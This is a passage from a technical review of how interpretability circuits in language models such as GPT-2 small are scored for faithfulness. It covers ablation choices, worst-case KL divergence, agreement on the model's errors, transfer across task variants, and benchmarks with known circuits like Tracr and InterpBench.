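Very high pessimistic scores usually occurred on prompts where the model's own effect, the denominator, was close to zero. Suppose the model's effect is 0.05 and the circuit's is 1.05. The gap is only 1, but the unfaithfulness is 1/0.05, or 20. If the effects on another prompt are 4 and 2, the gap is twice as large but the unfaithfulness is only 0.5. Wu and colleagues also found that the unnormalised gap tended to grow with the size of the model's effect, while the normalised score shrank. These trends held up well across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

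Division by a small number explains only part of the variation. When the model's effect is larger, the most important edges contribute much more and the minor edges only a little more. Minor edges therefore make up a larger share of the total on prompts with a small effect, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share. Wu and colleagues consider the variation largely benign and recommend averaging scores in a way that is more lenient towards these prompts.

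An unfaithfulness of 20 need not mean that the circuit's output is very different from the model's. But treating such scores leniently is risky, because the model may be nearly undecided on some of these prompts, and even a small gap between the outputs can then change which answer ranks first.

### KL divergence and the worst prompts

KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and weights each token by the model's probability, so a circuit does worst when it gives very little probability to a token the model favours. Unlike normalised faithfulness, KL divergence has no fixed value for a useless circuit, so a score is hard to interpret on its own. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 0.59 would mean the circuit gave that token a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean 0.015%.

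Those two figures are the average and the worst case for the IOI circuit in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. In that paper, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested how badly published circuits fail on individual prompts from each circuit's own task. They also tested the greater-than circuit, which completes prompts about wars and other events with a later year, and a docstring circuit. In the docstring task, a small attention-only model is given a Python function with partly written documentation and has to predict the next parameter name.

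For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of prompts, one clean and one corrupted, and computed the KL divergence for every pair. In the matched version, the corrupted prompt kept the same parts of the clean prompt that the original study had kept, such as the place and the object in IOI. In the unmatched version, any corrupted prompt could be paired with any clean one.

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Unmatched: mean | Unmatched: worst |
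|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

In the matched version, the worst IOI pair was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and the worst docstring pair more than 9. The IOI prompts that produced these outliers look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives somebody a necklace. The model predicts "Stephen", but the circuit predicts "Jacob" with high confidence. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst matched cases, its most likely completions were all permissible years.

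uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the unmatched version on the grounds that the published explanation of IOI does not involve the place or the object, so changing them should not matter. The IOI circuit did especially badly on prompts in which somebody gives a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs shared one corrupted prompt, and the circuit tended to predict that prompt's "file" parameter even though the clean prompt did not contain it.

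The sizes of the unmatched figures may be unreliable, however. In two of the paper's ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit and the model have the same top-ranked token. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit must give its top token a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. If the model is nearly certain of that token, the KL divergence can't be more than about 11, but the paper reports more than 13 for both pairs. The matched results are safer evidence, and they are enough to show that a low average can hide severe failures.

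The paper also calculates how many prompts such a test needs. To bound the 95th percentile of the divergence, a researcher can use the 96th percentile of the sample as a slightly cautious estimate. This estimate is too low only if at least 96% of the sample falls below the true 95th percentile, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. With 1,282 independent samples, the bound holds with 95% probability. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% probability and a margin of 0.05 percentage points takes 31,236 samples. No sample size gives a similar guarantee for the worst case, because the sample may always miss a rarer and worse prompt.

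### Reproducing the model's mistakes

To test whether circuits also reproduce the model's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues use agreement, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model choose the same answer from a fixed list of candidates. On IOI the candidates are the two names. Agreement takes no account of how large the margin is, only of which answer wins. Zhang and colleagues compute it separately for two groups of prompts:

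A_ok = the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice

A_err = the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer

The split matters because errors can be rare. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that never reproduced an error could still agree with the model on about 99% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested the circuits on all 884 errors and on 10,000 prompts that the model got right. These are the results under mean ablation, next to normalised faithfulness.

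| IOI circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement on correct answers | Agreement on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Greedy search | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge attribution | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learned mask | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand has a faithfulness close to 1, yet it gives the right answer on most of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The circuits found by the three automated methods also failed to reproduce most of the model's errors, even though all three methods minimised KL divergence from the model's output, which penalises a circuit for correcting the model.

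One possible reason is that the search uses very few examples of errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in the greedy search, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. But the rarity of errors explains at most part of the gap, which remained on a set of difficult science questions where errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. On those questions, a circuit with 1% of the edges of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model reproduced 80.3% of the correct choices and only 54.4% of the errors.

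The gap may also arise because the model makes its errors on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the answer. This explains part of the result. On the same questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges of the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct choices and 54.9% of its errors. When Zhang and colleagues kept only correct choices with margins similar to those of the errors, agreement fell to 46.7%, below the figure for errors. But on IOI, the gap remained for every circuit in the table after they matched the margins.

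Some circuits reproduce the model's errors about as often as its correct answers. On the docstring task, an edge-attribution circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation. But a small gap between the two rates can also mean that the circuit reproduces correct answers poorly. Switching from mean to resampling ablation cut the gap for the hand-found docstring circuit from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

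To find out what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to restore at particular positions in the prompt. Their extension added 63 combinations of head and position. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 errors, it raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random extensions with the same structure reached 17% to 41% agreement on errors. Favouring the repeated name by a constant amount, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reached 20%.

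They then examined the 137 errors that the extension had recovered. Much of the missing information came from the object in the sentence, which affects how the S-Inhibition Heads steer the Name Movers. They restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases by replacing the information from the object's position with what the word "snack" would have supplied. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the circuit's worst failures depend on the object, and contradicts the simple account of IOI, in which only the names matter.

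Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement on errors as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit. In one attempt to recover errors, they replaced the ablated components' outputs with values taken from prompts that the model had got wrong. This helped, but shifting the final logits towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors without restoring any of the model's computation.

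## How the choice of ablation and data changes the score

To compute a circuit's faithfulness score, the experimenter must choose what values the ablated components will send to the circuit, and the score depends on this choice. Two research groups could test the same edges on the same prompts, make no mistakes, and still report very different scores because they chose different values.

### Six choices

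Miller and colleagues identify six choices that any ablation test involves. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made all six the same way.

1. How finely to divide the model. A researcher can treat GPT-2 small as a set of layers, of heads and MLP layers, or of single neurons.
2. What kind of component to ablate. Ablating a Previous Token Head as a node withholds its signal from every later component, while ablating one of its edges might withhold the signal from a single Induction Head. The finest option is to ablate a whole path from input to output, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.
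3. What value to put in its place. The options include zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, and the value after adding random noise to the input.
4. Which token positions to ablate. The IOI circuit uses its Duplicate Token Heads only at the second "John". An experimenter can ablate these heads at all other positions or leave them running everywhere.
5. Which direction to work in. The experimenter can run the clean prompt and insert corrupted values, or run the corrupted prompt and restore clean ones.
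6. Which set of components to change. This can be the circuit or everything outside it.

Direction and set together give four different tests.

| Prompt | Intervention | Applied to | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Insert corrupted values | The circuit | The model fails |
| Corrupted | Restore clean values | The circuit | The model succeeds |
| Clean | Insert corrupted values | Everything else | The model succeeds |
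| Corrupted | Restore clean values | Everything else | The model still fails |

Restoring the circuit on a corrupted prompt and ablating everything else on a clean prompt both test whether the circuit is enough to produce the right answer. Restoring is more lenient because the restored components pass the clean signal to components outside the circuit, which can then contribute to the answer. Ablating everything outside the circuit blocks these routes.

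### Re-testing published circuits

Wang and colleagues got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit by ablating whole heads everywhere except at the positions the circuit lists. They replaced the ablated outputs with mean values from the three-name prompts. Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time.

Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. When the edge ablations also respected the listed positions, the median prompt scored well over 100%. This is awkward for the published circuit because the edge-level test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. Ablating at every position lowered the score, as did replacing the means with values from single three-name prompts, although the second effect was statistically significant only for heads.

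The score also rose as the mean was taken over more three-name prompts, probably because an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their particular names. Prompts that mention John before Mary scored consistently higher than prompts that mention Mary first. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a higher result than averaging first and then dividing. The scores of individual prompts varied widely under any one method, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

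Miller and colleagues argue that a score above 100% or below 0% would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in their circuit and might have led them to choose different edges.

The docstring circuit gave similar results. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads at all positions and measured how often the model ranked the correct parameter name first. At the edge level, the circuit scored much higher with mean ablation than with resampling, so its discoverers might have trusted it more or less depending on which they tried. Restricting the circuit to its listed positions changed the score a lot for both heads and edges. The low scores suggest that the circuit is also important at positions its description leaves out.

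The third case is a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that helps recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. The score is the share of prompts on which the right sport ranks highest of the three. The circuit scored 0% with resampling, far below its score with mean ablation. This doesn't show that the circuit is useless, because the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer. Ablating the entire model also gives 0% with resampling, but about 33%, or chance, with mean ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that the circuit's discoverers wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and never claimed to have the full circuit.

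### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task, so a set of prompts alone doesn't determine which circuit is correct. On IOI, resampling from a three-name prompt erases which names appeared and which one was repeated, but keeps the signal that a name should come next. Zero ablation removes that signal too. A circuit must therefore include the components that provide the signal to pass under zero ablation, but can omit them under resampling, because they still provide it when ablated.

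Researchers know how the tiny transformer X-Proportion works because Tracr, a compiler, turned a short program into its weights. The model reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Along one edge, from the input to an attention head, it uses only each token's position. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which preserves it because positions are the same in every prompt.

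Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the right answer when they tested three search methods that used or approximated resampling. None of the methods fully recovered that answer. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, using the circuit that resampling requires as the right answer, and all three methods recovered it perfectly. They had also changed two of the methods to work on edges instead of nodes, which may explain part of those two methods' improvement. The third method, the greedy search, already worked on edges.

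The claim holds for this kind of difference, where each ablation corresponds to a question a researcher might ask. One researcher may want to know how the model recognises that a name is due, while another may take that for granted. But the question also depends on the data used for the ablation, not only on its type. Replacing activations with their mean over ordinary web text would remove most of the information that a name is due, much as zero ablation does, while using the mean over the three-name prompts keeps it.

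Not every difference in the score corresponds to a difference in the task. Computing the average from seventy prompts per template instead of seven doesn't change what we want to know about how GPT-2 small does IOI. If the score changes with the number of prompts, that is better understood as measurement error and can be reduced by using more prompts.

### A case for one best replacement value

Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that one replacement value is better motivated than the others. They want to know how well the model could have done without a given component. In their terms, ablation can hurt performance by removing information the model needs (deletion) or by inserting misleading information (spoofing). Only the performance lost to deletion measures what the component contributed. The sports circuit's 0% is an example of spoofing.

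Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's value with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, and M_A(X, a) is its output when component A is set to a. L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E averages it over the task's prompts. For circuits, L is the KL divergence. Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean.

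Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal it. Resampling takes its value from a randomly chosen prompt, so its average damage is an average over many values, which cannot be lower than the damage from the best single value. Since none of these replacements contains information about the current prompt, Li and Janson attribute all the damage beyond that of the optimal constant to spoofing.

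Mean ablation can make information look important when the model doesn't use it. Suppose a component outputs 1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the next step squares it. The result is always 1, so the model doesn't use the sign. Mean ablation sets the component to 0, which changes the result to 0. Optimal ablation sets it to 1 or −1, which leaves the result at 1.

On IOI, for the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Its ranking of components by importance also had the highest rank correlation (0.907) with the ranking from carefully matched corrupted prompts, while zero ablation's had the lowest (0.590). Li and Janson consider matched prompts the best of the earlier options, but constructing them takes human ingenuity, and they can leak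 information because each one depends on the original prompt.

The differences were also large for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under matched prompts, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under random resampling. The hand-found IOI circuit also compared much better under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size was only 29% better, whereas under the other ablations, circuits found with learned masks were smaller than the hand-found one and had a divergence 84% to 85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that earlier methods had penalised the hand-found circuit for spoofing.

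The fitted constants may also make up for what a circuit lacks. A constant can contain information about the task as a whole, though not about the individual prompt. If 60% of the athletes in a set of prompts played football, constants that always favoured football would get 60% of the answers right with no circuit at all. This is less of a problem in IOI because the names are random, although the constants can still push the model towards outputting a name. The fit can also have many parameters. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP layers, each of which adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so replacing all of them would mean fitting about 120,000 numbers.

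The learned-mask search in Li and Janson's experiments trains the constants and the circuit together, so each can adapt to the other. Testing on new prompts would reveal constants overfitted to the training prompts, but not constants fitted to a regularity of the task, since the new prompts share it. A better check is to fit constants for the empty circuit as well and report its score, which shows how much the constants can achieve without any of the circuit's components.

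Optimal ablation also fails to detect components that cancel. In the earlier three-component model, zero is already an optimal constant for both h₂ and h₃, so the circuit {h₁} still gets a perfect score. Optimal ablation works well for measuring how much information about the particular prompt the omitted components supply. It cannot show how the model comes to predict a name at all, so Miller and colleagues' point applies to it too.

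### Testing nodes or edges

Suppose a circuit contains an edge from a Previous Token Head to one Induction Head. In edge-level evaluation, only that edge carries the Previous Token Head's unablated output. In node-level evaluation, this output reaches every later component, including through edges that the circuit leaves out. Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and report that most circuit studies use it.

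Their increase of up to 85 percentage points came from the sequence-copying task, where they tested the edges that the search had selected in every condition (four ranges of token frequency and a mixture). Across the five Pythia models, these edges had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at the edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at the node level. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model and widest in the largest, where this incomplete circuit failed most prompts at the edge level but looked nearly perfect at the node level.

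Makou and colleagues call this inflation, but node-level evaluation does not always give the higher score. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got higher scores at the edge level. The two results are compatible because the node-level result was apparently closer to the full model's in both cases. Node-level evaluation leaves more of the model running, including connections that oppose the behaviour. This raised an accuracy that was too low on the copying task and lowered a logit difference that was too high on IOI. In both cases, the node-level score partly reflects connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the form its discoverers specified, using edge ablation if they defined it as a set of edges and position-specific ablation if they listed positions.

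### Trying the circuit on other prompts

A new sample of prompts can change most of a circuit while barely changing its score. Makou and colleagues ran the circuit search three times for each range of token frequency, with new prompts each time. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits. Yet circuits did about as well on another sample's test prompts as on their own. The ratio of the average accuracies was between 0.990 and 1.017 in every model.

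Testing circuits on tokens from a different frequency range had a larger effect. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer tokens were 92.1% accurate on more common ones, but circuits found on common tokens were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rare tokens were larger and tended to contain the edges needed for common tokens.

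Under resampling, adding the edges selected for only one frequency range to the shared set helped that range 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. This advantage nearly disappeared under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so Makou and colleagues consider it an artefact of resampling. That conclusion looks too strong, because the three larger models could barely do the task under zero ablation, which left little advantage to detect. Under mean ablation, the measured advantage in those three models was larger than under resampling, at about 5 to 7 points, but too noisy to be significant.

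Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the prompts more, writing several versions of each of four tasks. For IOI, they added a third person, changed the word order, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". In entity binding, the model gets a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what a given box contains. They changed the number of boxes and which box the question was about. The other tasks were addition and continuing a repeated sequence. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model did poorly.

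For each version, they used edge attribution to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then calculated its normalised faithfulness on the other versions. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit scored lower than the one found on the target version by more than a noise threshold. They set the threshold by resampling the test prompts to see how much the score varied by chance.

| Task | Transfer in both directions | Transfer in one direction | Transfer in neither direction |
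|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One large drop was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the last box. On IOI, circuits for names and circuits for "Person X" labels failed on each other's prompts in all three models. Rai and colleagues regard failure in both directions as the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for different versions of one task. If a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

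However, some of the failures were mild. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for questions about the third and eighth boxes were one of the seven pairs that failed in both directions. The eighth box's circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, while the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure because the 12-point shortfall exceeded the threshold of 5.8. But 0.96 is closer than 1.08 to 1, the score for a perfect match with the model.

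A high score on a varied set of prompts does not show that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. All but 2% of the mixed circuit's edges were in at least one of the separate circuits, so it was mostly a combination of the two. Not every search method finds a circuit that works on both tasks. A cruder form of edge attribution, used on the same mixture, found a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

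Rai and colleagues propose separating such mixtures by grouping the prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This grouping completely separated the different tasks and mostly separated the versions in all seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

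Makou and colleagues found one mechanism behind different circuits, while Rai and colleagues find evidence of different mechanisms, but their experiments differ. Changing how common the tokens are leaves the procedure for copying a sequence the same, whereas finding the eighth box in a list may require something that finding the first does not. The fixed limit of 5% of edges could also explain part of the failure to transfer, because it may have excluded edges that both versions use. Both studies suggest that overlap between circuits is a poor guide to whether they do the same thing. In the data from Rai and colleagues, the median overlap (shared edges divided by all the edges in either circuit) was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for one direction and 0.45 for neither.

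### What a reported score must state

Two circuit scores are comparable only if both reports specify the six choices, the output measure, the averaging method, and the prompts. For mean ablation or resampling, the reports must also describe the replacement prompts and give their number. For optimal ablation, they should describe how the researchers fitted the constants and give the empty circuit's score with constants fitted for it. A single average is not enough if the prompts include several versions of the task, because the circuit may work on some and fail on others.

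The field's best-known score, 87%, can change with almost any detail of how it was measured. In rough terms, the 26 heads recover 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates, in both name orders. The MLP layers run normally, but a head runs normally only at the positions where the circuit uses it. Everywhere else, its output is replaced with its average over three-name prompts, about seven per template.

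If two published scores are based on different ablations or data, the safest way to compare them is to rerun both circuits under the same conditions. The same applies when comparing a circuit with a reference circuit. A search can appear to miss an edge only because the reference circuit was made using a different ablation, as happened with the X-Proportion model.

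## Checking the scores against circuits known in advance

A proxy score is only useful if better circuits get better scores. To check this, researchers need another way to tell which of two circuits is better. An ordinary trained model doesn't provide one, so they use reference circuits, which they treat as the right answer. A reference circuit can come from a program compiled into a transformer, a transformer trained to contain a chosen circuit, or earlier research that found a circuit by hand.

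### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler behind the X-Proportion model. The compiler takes programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, like an MLP layer. A select-aggregate operation selects certain positions and averages the values there, like an attention head.

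The compiler turns the program into a graph of operations and lists every value each operation can produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the prompt length are fixed. The compiler then replaces each operation with a hand-designed MLP or attention block, places each block in a later layer than the blocks it depends on, and fills in the weights. To compute the proportion of "x" characters, an MLP layer marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks so far. The residual stream of this compiled model has only 14 entries: 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer.

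Researchers know exactly what a compiled model computes, but it looks little like a trained one. The compiler reserves separate entries in the residual stream for each variable, whereas trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions (superposition). Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, add that most of the weights and activations in compiled models are zero. A search method might therefore succeed on them because there is so little outside the circuit for it to include by mistake. Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual streams of two of their models, partly to make them more realistic, but Gupta and colleagues point out that any component that was entirely zero remains zero after compression.

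Even a known program doesn't always settle which edges belong in the circuit, as the position edge in X-Proportion showed.

### Models trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues wanted models with known circuits that looked more like ordinary models, so they trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen. Of these, 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

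They built on interchange intervention training, an earlier method that first assigns each step of the program to a component of the new transformer. Each round of training uses two inputs. The program runs on the first input, except that one step takes the value it has on the second. The transformer also runs on the first input, except that the component assigned to that step takes the value it has on the second. Training then adjusts the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the program's.

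This leaves the unassigned components free to do almost anything. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a model that should compute 3x + 2 using one of its three components. The other two might output x and −x, which cancel, so the training would never detect them. The stricter version in *InterpBench* also replaces an unassigned component's value with its value on another input and penalises any resulting error. Gupta and colleagues trained their models until both kinds of intervention gave the right result every time on validation data.

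The models have spare attention heads outside the circuit, and their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models. Gupta and colleagues also ran the greedy search on 11 tasks, ablated the nodes it rejected, and measured accuracy. Accuracy for ordinary models correlated better with accuracy for the new models than with accuracy for compiled ones.

However, components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, and training doesn't limit what they do with unfamiliar inputs. Gupta and colleagues calculate the extra penalty by changing one component at a time, so it could miss two components that back each other up. Each model also does only one task and has too few features to show superposition. Because the researchers chose the circuits, the models can't show whether ordinary training produces circuits like them.

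Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 of these models. Greedy search was clearly better than a learned mask over nodes; Conmy and colleagues' results had left it unclear which of the two was better. Edge attribution with integrated gradients was competitive with greedy search, but plain edge attribution did poorly.

### Circuits found by hand

Hand-found circuits come from models that nobody designed for the test, so realism is less of a concern, but Hanna and colleagues warn that they may be unreliable as ground truth. The published 26-head circuit for IOI, for example, omits the MLP layers and the head positions that Zhang and colleagues later added. If a search found those parts, a comparison with the published circuit would count them as mistakes.

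### Overlap with a reference circuit

The simplest way to use a reference circuit is to count how many of its nodes or edges a search finds. Hanna and colleagues tested whether this overlap predicts output faithfulness in GPT-2 small. For IOI, they took the smallest edge-attribution circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit. Its faithfulness was 0%, no better than the empty circuit's. The same test on the greater-than task gave 51%.

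A circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still fail because it lacks one crucial edge. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits found by edge attribution overlapped heavily with those found by exact patching but did much worse. Hanna and colleagues think the edge attribution circuits did worse because they lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP layer.

Overlap looked more useful when Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits for nine tasks on one another's prompts. Faithfulness correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. Naturally, circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and identical circuits succeed, but moderate overlap predicted little. For example, one task asks for the country a capital city belongs to, and another asks for a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Their circuits had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit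 had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference.

Mueller and colleagues compared each method's full ranking of edges with a known circuit, so they didn't have to choose a cut-off. They trained their own InterpBench-style model for IOI and calculated each method's AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the known circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. Exact patching of each edge scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small (0.02). Edge attribution with mean ablation scored 0.78, among the highest, despite a mediocre CMD of 0.29 in GPT-2 small.

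This contrast suggests that CMD may have ranked the methods wrongly, but the two measures come from different models, so it isn't proof. The AUROC figures may also be imprecise. A random ranking should score 0.5 on average, but the three random rankings that Mueller and colleagues tried averaged 0.44.

### Comparing circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests the proxy scores by comparing two circuits of the same size and checking whether the one with the better score also reproduces more of the model's answers on new prompts. Equal size matters because a larger circuit would tend to do better by keeping more of the model.

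The study covers 14 tasks. Four use pretrained models with circuits that researchers found by hand: IOI, greater-than and acronyms (predicting an acronym's letters) in GPT-2 small, and the docstring task in a small attention-only model. The other ten use InterpBench models. InterpBench defines its circuits by their nodes, so the study's researchers converted them to edges by keeping every outgoing edge of each node. In the largest circuit, this turned 30 listed edges into 587.

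Each circuit gets two numbers. F is the proxy score, the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts, so higher is better. Q is the share of answers on 100 held-out prompts that agree with the full model's, including its mistakes. For greater-than, Q is instead the share of predicted years that are late enough. The researchers computed F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, but always measured Q under resampling, with replacement values from three other prompts in turn. Misranking occurs when the better circuit B and the worse circuit W satisfy

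Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

The researchers first looked for misranking without using any search method. They made altered copies of each reference circuit by replacing anywhere from one component to 75% of its components with an equal number from outside the circuit. In the pretrained models, KL divergence under resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered copies, depending on the task. For the greater-than task, the rate rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation.

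The InterpBench models allow a more telling comparison, between a circuit that researchers built in and an altered copy of it. Resampling misranked 50 of the 1,769 pairs, mean ablation misranked 84, and zero ablation misranked 539. Among the misranked pairs, the circuit with the better score had a lower Q, by a median of 0.11 percentage points under resampling and 7.15 under zero ablation.

In one of these models, zero ablation misranked 129 of 180 pairs, with an average loss of 61 points. The built-in circuit agreed with the full model on 99.89% of answers, so losses this large occur only when badly damaged copies score above it. One likely reason for the misranking is that InterpBench training lets components outside the circuit add constants, which zero ablation removes. Resampling from other prompts leaves these constants in place and did much better at identifying the built-in circuits.

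### Misranking among discovered circuits

Next, the researchers ran four search methods 30 times on each task, with different discovery prompts each time. They took a circuit the same size as the reference circuit from each run and compared pairs of distinct circuits from the same method. The table shows how often KL divergence misranked a pair on the four pretrained-model tasks, with the average loss in percentage points in brackets.

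| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| Greedy search | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned mask | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |
| All pairs | 18.0% (1.39) | 27.6% (2.28) | 41.2% (5.55) |

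These rates include 822 pairs, out of 5,316, that tied on held-out behaviour and so can't count as misranked. Without them, the overall misranking rate is 21% under resampling, 33% under mean ablation and 49% under zero ablation, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

Most of the losses under resampling were small, with a median of 0.67 percentage points, or two answers in 300 on a task with one answer per prompt. Many of the circuits that scored worse might well come out ahead on another hundred prompts. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of five points or more, which is less than 1% of all the pairs. Zero ablation produced 506 losses of that size. A researcher who uses resampling to choose between two circuits from the same search will therefore often pick the worse one, but it will rarely be much worse.

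Changing the output measure didn't help much. Under resampling, the logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs, the difference in probabilities 17.6%, and KL divergence 18.0%. All three measures gave the worse circuit the better score in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (counting each pair once for each kind of ablation), so a circuit can be the worse of two even when all three measures favor it.

On the ten InterpBench tasks, KL divergence misranked 8.7% of pairs under resampling, 12.0% under mean ablation and 28.9% under zero ablation. The lower rates may be due to the tasks or the larger number of ties as much as to the models.

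### How good the discovered circuits were

The study also compares the search methods by held-out behaviour. The table gives the average Q of each method's distinct circuits, in percent. The last row is the average over the ten InterpBench tasks.

| Task | Reference circuit | Edge attribution | With integrated gradients | Greedy search | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
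| Greater-than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronym | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |
| InterpBench | 99.0 | 86.7 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.2 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients was the most dependable method. Plain edge attribution did badly on two InterpBench models. On one of them it averaged 25.8%, while the version with integrated gradients reached 100%. These results agree with Gupta and colleagues' findings.

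The learned masks had the highest average on greater-than and docstring and the lowest on IOI and acronyms. The researchers limited every run to 30 minutes and the masks to 300 training updates. The runs on IOI, greater-than and acronyms all reached 300 updates within the time limit, so longer training might have improved the two poor results. The researchers also used a single setting for how strongly the masks favoured small circuits, then cut the results to the required size. The table therefore shows how learned masks performed in this setup, and the 33.1% for acronyms may not be the best they can do.

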